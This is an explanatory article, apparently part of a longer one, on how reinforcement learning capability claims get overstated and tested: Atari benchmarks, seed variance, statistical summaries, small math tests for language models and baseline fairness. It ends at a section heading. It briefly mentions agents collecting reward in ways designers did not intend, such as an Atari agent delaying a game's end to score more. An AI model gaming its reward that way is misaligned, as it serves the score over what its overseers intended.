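# Overstated claims about reinforcement learning and how they are tested

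## What reinforcement learning is and what a capability claim asserts

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play video games and Go, control robots, lay out computer chips and solve mathematics problems in words. They have also argued for years about whether such results support the claims made about them. Following those arguments requires knowing what an RL experiment measures, which a single video game can illustrate.

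### One game

In Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick the ball hits. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described a program, the deep Q-network (DQN), that learned to play Breakout and 48 other Atari games from the screen image and the score.

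The program is the agent and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives the latest screen images and picks a joystick action. The environment returns a new image and a reward, which here is the change in the score. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In DQN a neural network estimates how much reward will follow each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps trying alternatives. The training algorithm then shifts the estimates towards the rewards the agent received.

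A good move in Breakout may pay off only seconds later, so the agent has to maximise more than the next reward. Its target is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. In the notation of Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

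where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. Chance enters both the game and the agent's choices, and RL therefore looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, the average over all the ways a game could go:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_0]$$

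This formula has no terms for paddles or bricks. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN still learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back.

A run is one complete training from scratch. For DQN that meant 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the network's starting values. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) trained an agent ten times on one of the simplest standard tasks, balancing a pendulum, changing only the seed, and three of the ten runs failed.

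Researchers compare methods using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Arcade Learning Environment, a set of several dozen Atari games, has been used as a benchmark since 2013. A score on it means little without a baseline to compare it with, such as the score of an older algorithm, an untrained agent or a human player.

### A language model as the agent

The same vocabulary fits a language model that answers mathematics questions. The model is the policy. Its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes one after another, and the environment consists of a set of problems and a program that checks answers. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, the program compares that answer with the known solution, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It also works for computer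 code, which a program can check by running tests.

In a common version of the method, the model answers each problem several times. Suppose it writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these differences. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the expected return is the probability that the model answers a problem correctly.

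Two features of this set-up affect what one can conclude from it. First, the program usually checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the right number earns full reward. Second, DQN began with a network of random values, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous body of text before RL begins. The model at this earlier stage is called the base model, and it can already do some of what the model can do after RL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers such reasoning models alongside RL from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers supply the reward.

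### From a score to an ability

A capability claim is a statement about what a system or method can do, beyond the score it obtained. The word "can" does not specify how often the system succeeds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced an agent called DreamerV3 and tested it in the video game Minecraft. Every trained agent found at least one diamond during training, but at the end of the training budget, the agent obtained diamonds in 0.4 per cent of episodes, or one in 250. Both results support the sentence "the agent can find diamonds", but a reader who has only that sentence will probably expect a higher success rate.

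Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point as a formula: $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$. A measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$, and the more ambitious the inference, the more assumptions need evidence of their own. They wrote about benchmarks for prediction, such as the image collection ImageNet, but the reasoning carries over to RL. For RL the most common inferences from a score are these:

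| Claim | What it adds to the score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The method scored X | Nothing | An exact account of the tasks, time limits, scoring rule and number of runs |
| It reliably beats another method | The order would stay the same if someone trained both again | Several runs of each method and the spread between them |
| RL caused the gain | Without the RL there would be no gain | A comparison that changes only the RL and keeps data, computing power and test rules fixed |
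| The gain holds in new conditions | Performance survives changes to the task | Tests in conditions that did not occur in training |
| The system has a new ability | The score reflects a skill that the system lacked before | A definition of the skill, tests that a system without it would fail, and a measurement from before training |

The claims do not build on one another in a strict order. A gain can hold in new conditions even if something other than RL produced it, and an agent can acquire a real skill in one lucky run out of ten. But each claim needs evidence beyond the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that scores 82 per cent on a benchmark. Unless someone has checked that the grading rule captures the intended capability, the score does not show that the agent has 82 per cent of that capability.

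A more modest claim is often better supported. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a test in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures and ran well-known models on it again. The models did 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same, so claims about which model was better still held, while claims about how often each model was right did not.

### "Superhuman at Atari"

Atari researchers usually report a human-normalised score:

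$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

The scale sets random play at 0 per cent and the human player at 100. For Breakout, *Atari-5* (2022) lists 1.72 points for random play and 30.5 for the average human. DreamerV3 scored 384, or about 1,330 per cent. The same DreamerV3 results list the human world record as 864 points. If 100 per cent is set at the record instead of the average human, the same score is 44 per cent.

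Whether an agent counts as "human-level" therefore depends heavily on which human it is compared with. Mnih and colleagues used a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, without sound. They counted 75 per cent of the tester's score as "human-level", and DQN reached that in 29 of 49 games. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, pointed out that players had set the world records over several hours of play. The median world record is about 4,400 per cent on the usual scale. When Toromanoff and colleagues rescaled scores so that the world record was 100 per cent, their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, which was then the state of the art, had a median of 3.1 per cent.

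The experiments establish the scores, but it is less clear whether Rainbow-IQN reliably beats its predecessor, Rainbow. Rainbow's median was 2.83 per cent, 0.3 points below Rainbow-IQN's. Training on the full set of games took about a year of computing on one graphics processor, so Toromanoff and colleagues did it once per method. They used five seeds on only 14 games, where results varied by about 0.2 points from seed to seed. They took this as a sign of stability, but the variation is not much smaller than the gap between the two methods. Deciding whether such a gap is reliable takes statistical tools.

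An Atari agent starts from random play, so training plainly accounts for its rise above that level, but it is harder to establish which part of the method caused the gain. Kumaran and Hassabis had direct evidence on one component of DQN, a store of past experience from which the agent relearns. When the team switched it off, performance fell severely. Comparisons between papers are much weaker evidence. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter standard rules, which among other things withheld the signal that the agent had lost a life, and its median score against the records fell from 4.20 to 2.61 per cent. That loss of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8 points that separated Rainbow from the much older DQN when both followed the same rules. Someone comparing scores published under different rules could therefore mistake an effect of the rules for an effect of the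 algorithm.

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and tested it on that game, so "superhuman at Atari" describes a collection of single-game networks. Even within one game, the same actions always produced the same results in the original environment. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) showed that testing there could not distinguish a robust player from one that had memorised a sequence of moves. Altered versions of the games test more directly whether a player can handle new conditions.

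Finally, a capability claim asserts the ability itself, which a high score does not always show. DQN's tunnel is good evidence of skill because one can watch the agent dig it. The evidence is less clear in the game *James Bond*. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported that one agent learned to clear the game for about 30,000 points, while a variant learned to delay the ending and collected around 140,000. The variant scores higher, but whether it is better at the game depends on what one meant by "better" before seeing the scores. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether the base model could already produce the right answers if it had more attempts.

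Agent57, developed by Badia and colleagues, was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. Fan and colleagues later surpassed 24 human world records. The claims "better than a briefly practised human in every game" and "better than any recorded human in 24 games" are therefore well supported. "Superhuman at Atari" goes further than either result if it means better than the best people in every game.

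### What makes a claim overstated

An overstated claim is one that is stronger than the evidence supports at the time it is made. If a team trains two methods once each and announces that the first is reliably better, the claim is overstated even if fifty later runs confirm it. A false claim is one that does not match the facts. Careful researchers can make false claims without overstating their evidence, because even a well-run experiment with many seeds can give a misleading result by chance.

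An honest error is different again, because the evidence itself is wrong, not the step from evidence to claim. Toromanoff and colleagues called the highest published score for the game *Atlantis*, 2,311,815 points, "almost certainly wrong" because apparently no agent could reach it within the 30 minutes allowed. They attributed the error to confusion over time limits. Another team had made the same mistake and published a correction. Neither case suggests that anyone exaggerated a result.

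A claim can also become overstated when other people retell it. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), which argues that Atari agents were far from superhuman, says the Agent57 team claimed "superhuman performance". In the abstract and introduction of the Agent57 paper, Badia and colleagues claim more cautiously that their agent beat the standard human benchmark, and they concede that this benchmark may underestimate what people can do.

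Finally, a forecast is a statement about what will happen. Evidence can make it more or less reasonable, but an experiment on today's system cannot establish it. Writing a forecast in the present tense causes problems because "RL will solve this" needs quite different support from "RL solves this". Likewise, "RL cannot solve this" needs quite different support from "RL does not solve this yet".

### Irpan's essay of 2018

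Alex Irpan kept that last distinction in the best-known sceptical text on the subject, which he wrote while working on robotics at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He wrote that deep RL (RL with neural networks) "doesn't really work yet". Whenever someone asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he said no, and he thought this answer was right at least 70 per cent of the time.

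His reasons were mostly practical. Rainbow needed about 83 hours of play to reach human-level scores on games that most people pick up in minutes. Methods built for a particular problem usually beat RL on it. Agents found ways to collect reward that their designers had not intended, and results changed with the random seed. He looked for uses of deep RL in real products and could name only two projects, both at Google.

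The essay's 70 per cent figure is an impression, not a count. Irpan told readers that he mostly cited papers for their failures and left out their successes, so the essay is not a survey. He also wrote "I believe it can work", and ended by inviting people to ask him again in a few years. Anyone who cites the essay as proof that RL is a dead end is therefore overstating it. One future he found plausible was that RL would serve only as a finishing step, applied to a system that had already learned most of what it needed in some other way. RL has since become a standard part of training leading language models, in nearly that role.

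## Whether an improvement exceeds chance

Rainbow-IQN's lead of 0.3 points over Rainbow came from a single training run per method on most of the games. A second run of each might have widened, closed or reversed the gap. A gap is more likely to persist after retraining if it is large compared with the differences between runs of the same method.

### Why two runs differ

Two runs of the same reinforcement learning (RL) method can end with very different results because small random differences early in training can grow. The runs start from different random network values, try different exploratory actions and encounter different random events in the environment. Random starting values also affect systems that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, but every run of those systems sees the same examples. An RL agent produces its own training data, so an agent that stumbles on a rewarding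 trick early collects more experience of it and gets better at it, while another agent may never find it.

Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem of variation between runs. Graphics processors can carry out the same sum in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained an Atari agent with 100 different seeds, then again with the same seeds, and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied such sources of randomness one at a time. Even a perfectly repeatable program would only reproduce one run, while a claim that one method is better also covers runs nobody has done.

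A comparison based on few runs can easily rank the worse method first. Suppose method A solves 55 per cent of tasks on average over very many runs and method B solves 50 per cent, and single runs scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a team runs each method $n$ times and compares the averages, the difference has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2/n}$ points. With one run each, that is 14 points, nearly three times the true gap. If the scatter follows a bell curve, method B comes out ahead in about 36 per cent of such comparisons. With five runs each, it comes out ahead in 21 per cent, and with twenty, in 6 per cent.

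### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, gave the best-known demonstration that different random seeds can make one algorithm look like two. They trained a simulated two-legged figure called HalfCheetah to run, using TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update may change the policy. They did this ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. A standard test for a difference between two averages gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which most readers would take as strong evidence that one group had used a better algorithm.

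There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the paper shows one of them. The experiment therefore proves that such a split can happen but doesn't measure how often. It still mattered because five runs was a normal number at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Some teams had also run more trials and reported only the best few.

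Henderson and colleagues also compared two algorithms, ACKTR and DDPG, on a walking task. ACKTR scored 44 per cent higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −81 to +112 per cent, so the data were compatible with ACKTR being much better or much worse.

More seeds would narrow that interval, but they would not remove the differences between implementations that the same paper reported. Three public implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Differences in code that papers often didn't describe could change a result more than many proposed improvements did.

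### A hundred runs per algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much chance affects comparisons across a whole benchmark, Atari 100k, which allows an agent two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. Most published results on it used three or five runs. The team trained five influential algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game and scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training.

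Because the researchers had 100 runs, they could imitate smaller studies. They drew, say, five runs at random, calculated the score that a paper would have reported, put the runs back and repeated this 100,000 times. Papers usually reported a median, calculated by averaging the human-normalised scores for each game over the runs and taking the middle of the 26 averages. The simulated medians varied widely, so DER may be better than OTR even though the published medians put OTR ahead.

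The median is also biased, meaning that it is wrong on average as well as noisy. For example, suppose game A always gives 0.2, game B always gives 0.3, and game C gives 0 in half of its runs and 1 in the other half, so its true average is 0.5. The median of the three true averages is 0.3. A study with one run per game finds a median of 0.3 when game C gives 1 and 0.2 when it gives 0, which averages to 0.25. With two runs per game, the expected median rises to 0.275, and it approaches 0.3 as the number of runs increases.

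In the Atari data, the expected median for SPR changed by 0.03 between studies of 5 runs and studies of 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a version of DrQ. The bias from using few runs differs in size and direction between algorithms, so comparing them does not cancel it out.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on Atari 100k require 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that experimenters commonly assumed were enough. In one test they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. They needed 25 runs to reliably detect a rise of 25 per cent and 100 runs to detect one of 10 per cent. Few research groups have the computing power for this. The whole study took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

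### Getting more out of a few runs

Because most groups will keep working with 3 to 10 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended better ways to summarise them. Suppose an agent has had four runs on each of two games, with these human-normalised scores (1 is the human level):

- Game one: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3
- Game two: 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 6.0

The mean of the eight scores is 1.11, which is above the human level, although only one run exceeded that level. The median, 0.35, is robust to the outlier, but it depends only on the two middle scores, however good or bad the others are.

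The **interquartile mean** is a compromise between the two. One sorts the scores, drops the lowest quarter (0 and 0.1) and the highest quarter (1.0 and 6.0), and averages the rest:

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9}{4} = 0.45$$

If the 6.0 had been 60, the mean would have risen to 7.86 and the interquartile mean would have stayed at 0.45. If the 0.2 had been 0, the interquartile mean would have dropped to 0.425 and the median would have stayed at 0.35. On Atari 100k, the interquartile mean also had much less bias than the median. For SPR, it moved by only 0.006 between 3 runs and 100, while the median moved by 0.05. However, the interquartile mean discards real successes and failures along with flukes, so a method that makes progress only on the hardest games may get no credit. To capture such progress, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the average of the bottom quarter.

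A **performance profile** avoids choosing a single number. For every threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that scored above it. With $M$ games, $N$ runs per game and $x_{m,n}$ for the score of run $n$ on game $m$, this is

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, 7 of 8 runs lie above 0, 3 of 8 above 0.5 and 1 of 8 above 1. Plotted for two methods, the curves show at once whether one is ahead at every threshold. Often they cross. On the full Atari benchmark, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human level, but fewer runs above most lower thresholds.

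Both summaries need a measure of uncertainty, which the **stratified bootstrap** provides by resampling the runs. It draws four scores at random from the four for game one, returning each score before the next draw. This might give 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. It does the same separately for game two, which might give 0.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 0.4. The interquartile mean of these eight numbers is 0.425. After many thousands of repetitions, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the results, and the range of the rest is a 95 per cent confidence interval. "Stratified" means that it draws separately for each game, so no game is over- or under-represented in a resample.

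If many teams repeated the experiment with new runs and each calculated such an interval, about 95 per cent of the intervals should contain the true value. Agarwal and colleagues checked this against 200 runs of DER. The method worked well with about ten or more runs, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. The interval also does not measure how the result would vary with other games. When the team resampled the games as well as the runs, the uncertainty became much larger. With a single run per game, as in most of the Rainbow-IQN comparison, there are no other runs to resample within a game.

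These tools weakened the evidence for many published rankings. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels, the team calculated how likely a newer method was to beat an older one on a randomly chosen game. For several published improvements, the probability was only 50 to 70 per cent, where 50 per cent means no advantage.

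The newer methods may still have been better. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real. Concluding from five runs that SPR was no improvement would also have overstated the evidence. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to yes-or-no significance tests, which Henderson and colleagues had recommended.

### Reporting the maximum

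Some scores were too high because researchers reported the best of several results. CURL's developers evaluated their agent ten times during training and reported the best result. SUNRISE's developers tried eight settings and kept the best one for each game.

Reporting only the highest of several measurements makes noise look like progress. If ten measurements scatter around the same true value in a bell curve, the highest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above that value. The highest of eight is about 1.4 above it. The comparison is fair only if the older method's score is also the highest of the same number of measurements, which was not the case here.

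Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, the baseline for both CURL and SUNRISE, the same ways those methods had been scored. Under CURL's procedure, DER scored far above CURL's published result. Under the normal procedure, which scores only the finished agent, DER also appeared to be better than CURL, so the published ranking was probably backwards. To imitate SUNRISE's procedure, they gave DER eight "settings" that changed nothing and picked the best-scoring one for each game. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported gain.

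Reporting the maximum score from ten training runs tests the method of training ten agents and keeping the best. A user could do the same, but it takes ten times as much training as a single run, and the whole procedure has to be repeated several times to measure how well it works.

### Small tests for language models

For language models there is a further source of chance, the test itself. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) separates the two for control tasks. With $N$ training runs and $M$ test episodes per run, the variance of the average score is

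$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{test}}}{NM}$$

More test episodes reduce only the second term. In mathematics tests for language models, that second term can be very large.

The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME'24), a popular test, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 30}$, or about 9 points, and a 95 per cent interval extends about 18 points either way. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculates 4.4 points either way for 500 questions and 3.1 for 1,000. Choosing the best version of a model on a small test is also a way of reporting a maximum, which chance can inflate. Verma once selected a version of a search agent that scored 66.7 per cent on about 36 trivia questions,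 but it scored 55.6 per cent on 500.

Part of this uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and part from the model, which picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the second part in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME'24 and a 40-question test. Their later results for small models on AIME'24 show lower standard deviations of 3 to 8 points, which are still as large as many claimed improvements. They recommend at least ten evaluations on tests of this size. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's AIME'24 score varying by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

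The team then retested published RL models under uniform rules. The table shows some of the results as average percentages and standard deviations over ten evaluations (three for MATH500, a test of 500 problems).

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, before RL | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
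| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, before RL | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

The first four rows concern a small model that had already learned by imitating the written solutions of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent from further RL, but the retest showed no significant gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged DeepScaleR to be the only RL model built on this starting point that improved robustly across the tests.

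The last two rows show a different result. Qwen2.5-Math had not had this preparation, and RL raised its MATH500 score by 15 points, far more than chance could explain. Other RL methods also produced significant gains on such models. The paper therefore did not find that RL gains on mathematics are noise, although readers could easily conclude this from its abstract.

Oat-Zero gained nothing on AIME'25, the following year's exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting, meaning that the training suited the older test in particular. Chance differences in which 30 problems each exam contains may also have contributed, since repeating the same exam ten times does not average them out.

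The paper also concludes, from a chart, that the weaker models' improvements lie within the scatter of the starting model's individual evaluations. But an average of ten evaluations varies only about a third as much as a single one. Measured against that smaller variation, STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, which would usually count as significant. It gained at most 1.7 points on the other five tests, so the overall judgement of little improvement still looks reasonable, but "within the noise" is too strong for the AIME'24 result.

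All these evaluations used one published copy of each model. They show how consistently that copy scores, but they don't show how the model would score if someone ran the training again.

Differences between training runs are easy to confuse with luck in the sampled answers. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined a report that some hard problems resist RL even when the model occasionally solves them. They trained a small model five times and found that the runs disagreed about which problems were hard. Then they tested a single trained model twice, with 32 answers per problem each time. This alone reproduced about 81 per cent of the disagreement, so most of the apparent difference between training runs was luck in the answers. The model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, but at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones, so the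 underlying effect did not disappear.

### Two reversals in one paper

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeated their own experiments with a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots, using clicks and keystrokes. They trained the model with a combination of an RL term and imitation of corrections from a stronger model.

An earlier draft of the paper claimed that training could not teach the agent to click a particular filter button on a job site, because the agent had clicked it in 0 of 14 cases. Training with five seeds and testing on fresh examples then gave success rates of 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent, an average of 53. Results varied widely between seeds, and the original zero came from an unlucky run.

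Their other mistake was optimistic and came from a single series of runs, in which success on a different task rose from 47 to 82 per cent as they added training examples. When they repeated the series with three draws of data, the averages were 44, 25 and 40 per cent, with no steady rise. Small samples can evidently make a method look unworkable as easily as they can make it look effective.

To find the source of the variation, they trained the agent on three tasks with every combination of three data samples and eight seeds. Testing a finished agent again gave the same result each time, unlike in the mathematics tests. The seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance. On the hardest task, the largest source was the choice of data sample, at 48 per cent, which a team that varied only the seed would have missed.

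The average of 53 per cent also describes the button task poorly. In a set of ten runs, the results clustered around 9 and 80 per cent, with little in between. The evidence for two separate clusters is modest (p = 0.07), but plotting the individual runs, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends, would alert readers to the possibility.

Sahu and Pandey calculated how such variation could affect the improvements that other teams publish from single runs. With the spread found in their own unstable tasks, a true gain of 7.7 points would appear as a loss in 33 to 44 per cent of comparisons. They did not rerun other teams' experiments, so the calculation shows the risk of relying on single runs but does not estimate how many published results are wrong.

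### When one run is enough

The number of runs a claim needs depends on the size of the effect. Verma uses a standard formula for the number of runs per method:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The values $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 5 points, as in his experiments, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 takes 44 and a gain of 2 takes about 99. By the same formula, a 20-point gain takes only one, but $\sigma$ cannot be estimated from a single run, so it has to come from earlier experiments on the same kind of task.

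Advice about the number of seeds varies widely, partly because roughly estimating one method's average score takes far fewer seeds than ranking methods that perform almost equally well. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for RL with safety limits, used 20 seeds in each of eight environments and found that on most tasks, using more than five only slightly reduced the uncertainty in a method's average score. It also warned that using only a few seeds can make the variation look smaller than it is. *Position* (2024) concluded that reliably identifying the best of several algorithms can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per environment.

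Whether variation between seeds is small depends on the size of the improvement being tested. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which studied agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, found average variances between seeds of roughly 0.003 to 0.004 and reasonably concluded that they did not drive the large differences under study. Those variances correspond to a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points in success rate, which would obscure a 2-point improvement.

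Verma also argues that a single run can be enough. He measured the average number of tokens accepted under EAGLE-3, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and a large model accepts or rejects them. He had many prompts from one run, the results differed little between them, and changing the randomness of the model's word choice moved the result by only 1.6 percentage points. He therefore estimated the uncertainty at about 2 points either way without a second run. The argument works for a measurement that averages over many similar cases. Verma does not extend it to a 2-point accuracy gain from RL, because that uncertainty comes from training, and measuring one trained model more carefully cannot show how a second one would have turned out.

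## Whether the comparison is fair

Repeating an experiment shows how reliably a new method beats its baseline, but not whether the baseline was reasonable. Suppose a team spends a month tuning its new method, leaves an older method on default settings, and then runs each 50 times. The new method wins by 10 points, with a narrow confidence interval. Anyone who repeated the experiment would find the same gap, yet all of it could come from the month of tuning.

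A reported gain therefore has two parts:

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{reported}} = (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{fair}}) + (S_{\text{fair}} - S_{\text{reported}})$$

Here $S_{\text{new}}$ is the new method's score, $S_{\text{reported}}$ is the baseline's published score, and $S_{\text{fair}}$ is what the baseline would have scored under equal treatment. The first bracket is the improvement, and the second is how much unequal treatment lowered the baseline's score. Extra runs measure the sum of the two more precisely but cannot separate them.

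A fair comparison gives both methods a similar search for good settings and similar amounts of computing power and training data. With language models, the prompt (the text that surrounds each question) and the scoring program must also suit both. If the scoring program accepts only "1/2", a model that writes "0.5" loses a mark even though its answer is correct.

The right baseline also depends on the claim. A comparison between two algorithms mainly requires equal tuning and computing power, which are also at issue in the dispute over chip layouts. If the claim is that RL improved a model's reasoning, the baseline should be the model before RL training, with a good ordinary prompt and sensible settings. Changing a prompt takes little effort and teaches the model nothing, so a gain that a better prompt can match is poor evidence of learning.

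### Two earlier cases

By 2018, simulated walking robots were a standard benchmark for RL with neural networks. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) tried a much simpler method on them in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their policy was a single table of numbers that converted the robot's sensor readings directly into movements. The method tries a small random change to the table and the opposite change, then moves the table towards whichever collected more reward. With a few refinements, such as putting all sensor readings on a common scale, it matched the best published methods on these tasks and used at most a fifteenth of the computing that the fastest competing method needed.

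The random search result undermined the inference that high scores on these tasks demonstrated the value of neural networks and elaborate algorithms. That inference was unsafe without a simple baseline for comparison. The result did not show that learning by trial and error from reward fails, since random search also learns this way.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined why an algorithm called PPO usually beat its predecessor, TRPO. PPO limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to push an action's probability beyond a set range. But the standard PPO code also contained details that had little to do with clipping, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The team tested both algorithms with and without these details and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage. The PPO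 code did produce better results, but these had been wrongly attributed to clipping.

### Gains from random rewards

A dispute in 2025 raised the same problem for language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same problem. In one experiment, they used the equivalent of a coin toss to decide whether to reward each answer.

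After 300 training steps with random rewards, the model's score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, from 49.4 to 70.8 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. (An earlier announcement gave 28.8, but the full paper and its 2026 revision both give 29.1.) Rewarding answers that matched a known wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the requested box raised it by 13.8.

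Chance variation in test scores cannot explain these gains. On 500 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gain from random rewards is about seven times that. However, spurious rewards mostly failed to help models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65 per cent of its answers, it wrote Python code and predicted the output itself, because it could not run the code. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, against 28.0 per cent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90 per cent. The difference in accuracy could arise if the model wrote code mainly for easier problems, so the team also made the original model begin every answer with "Let's solve this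 using Python." Its score rose to 64.4 per cent, which suggests that the code itself helped.

Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down on average, so it is less clear why they would strengthen this habit. The team argues that clipping introduces a bias. In their setup, the limits lay 20 per cent above and below a token's previous probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, whereas a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so training reinforces what the model already tends to do. When the team switched clipping off, the average gain disappeared, although some individual runs still improved substantially.

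Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt this explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they found that clipping made the model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone was not enough to improve its scores. They propose instead that random rewards harm accurate models less because these models produce fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

### The baselines in seven papers

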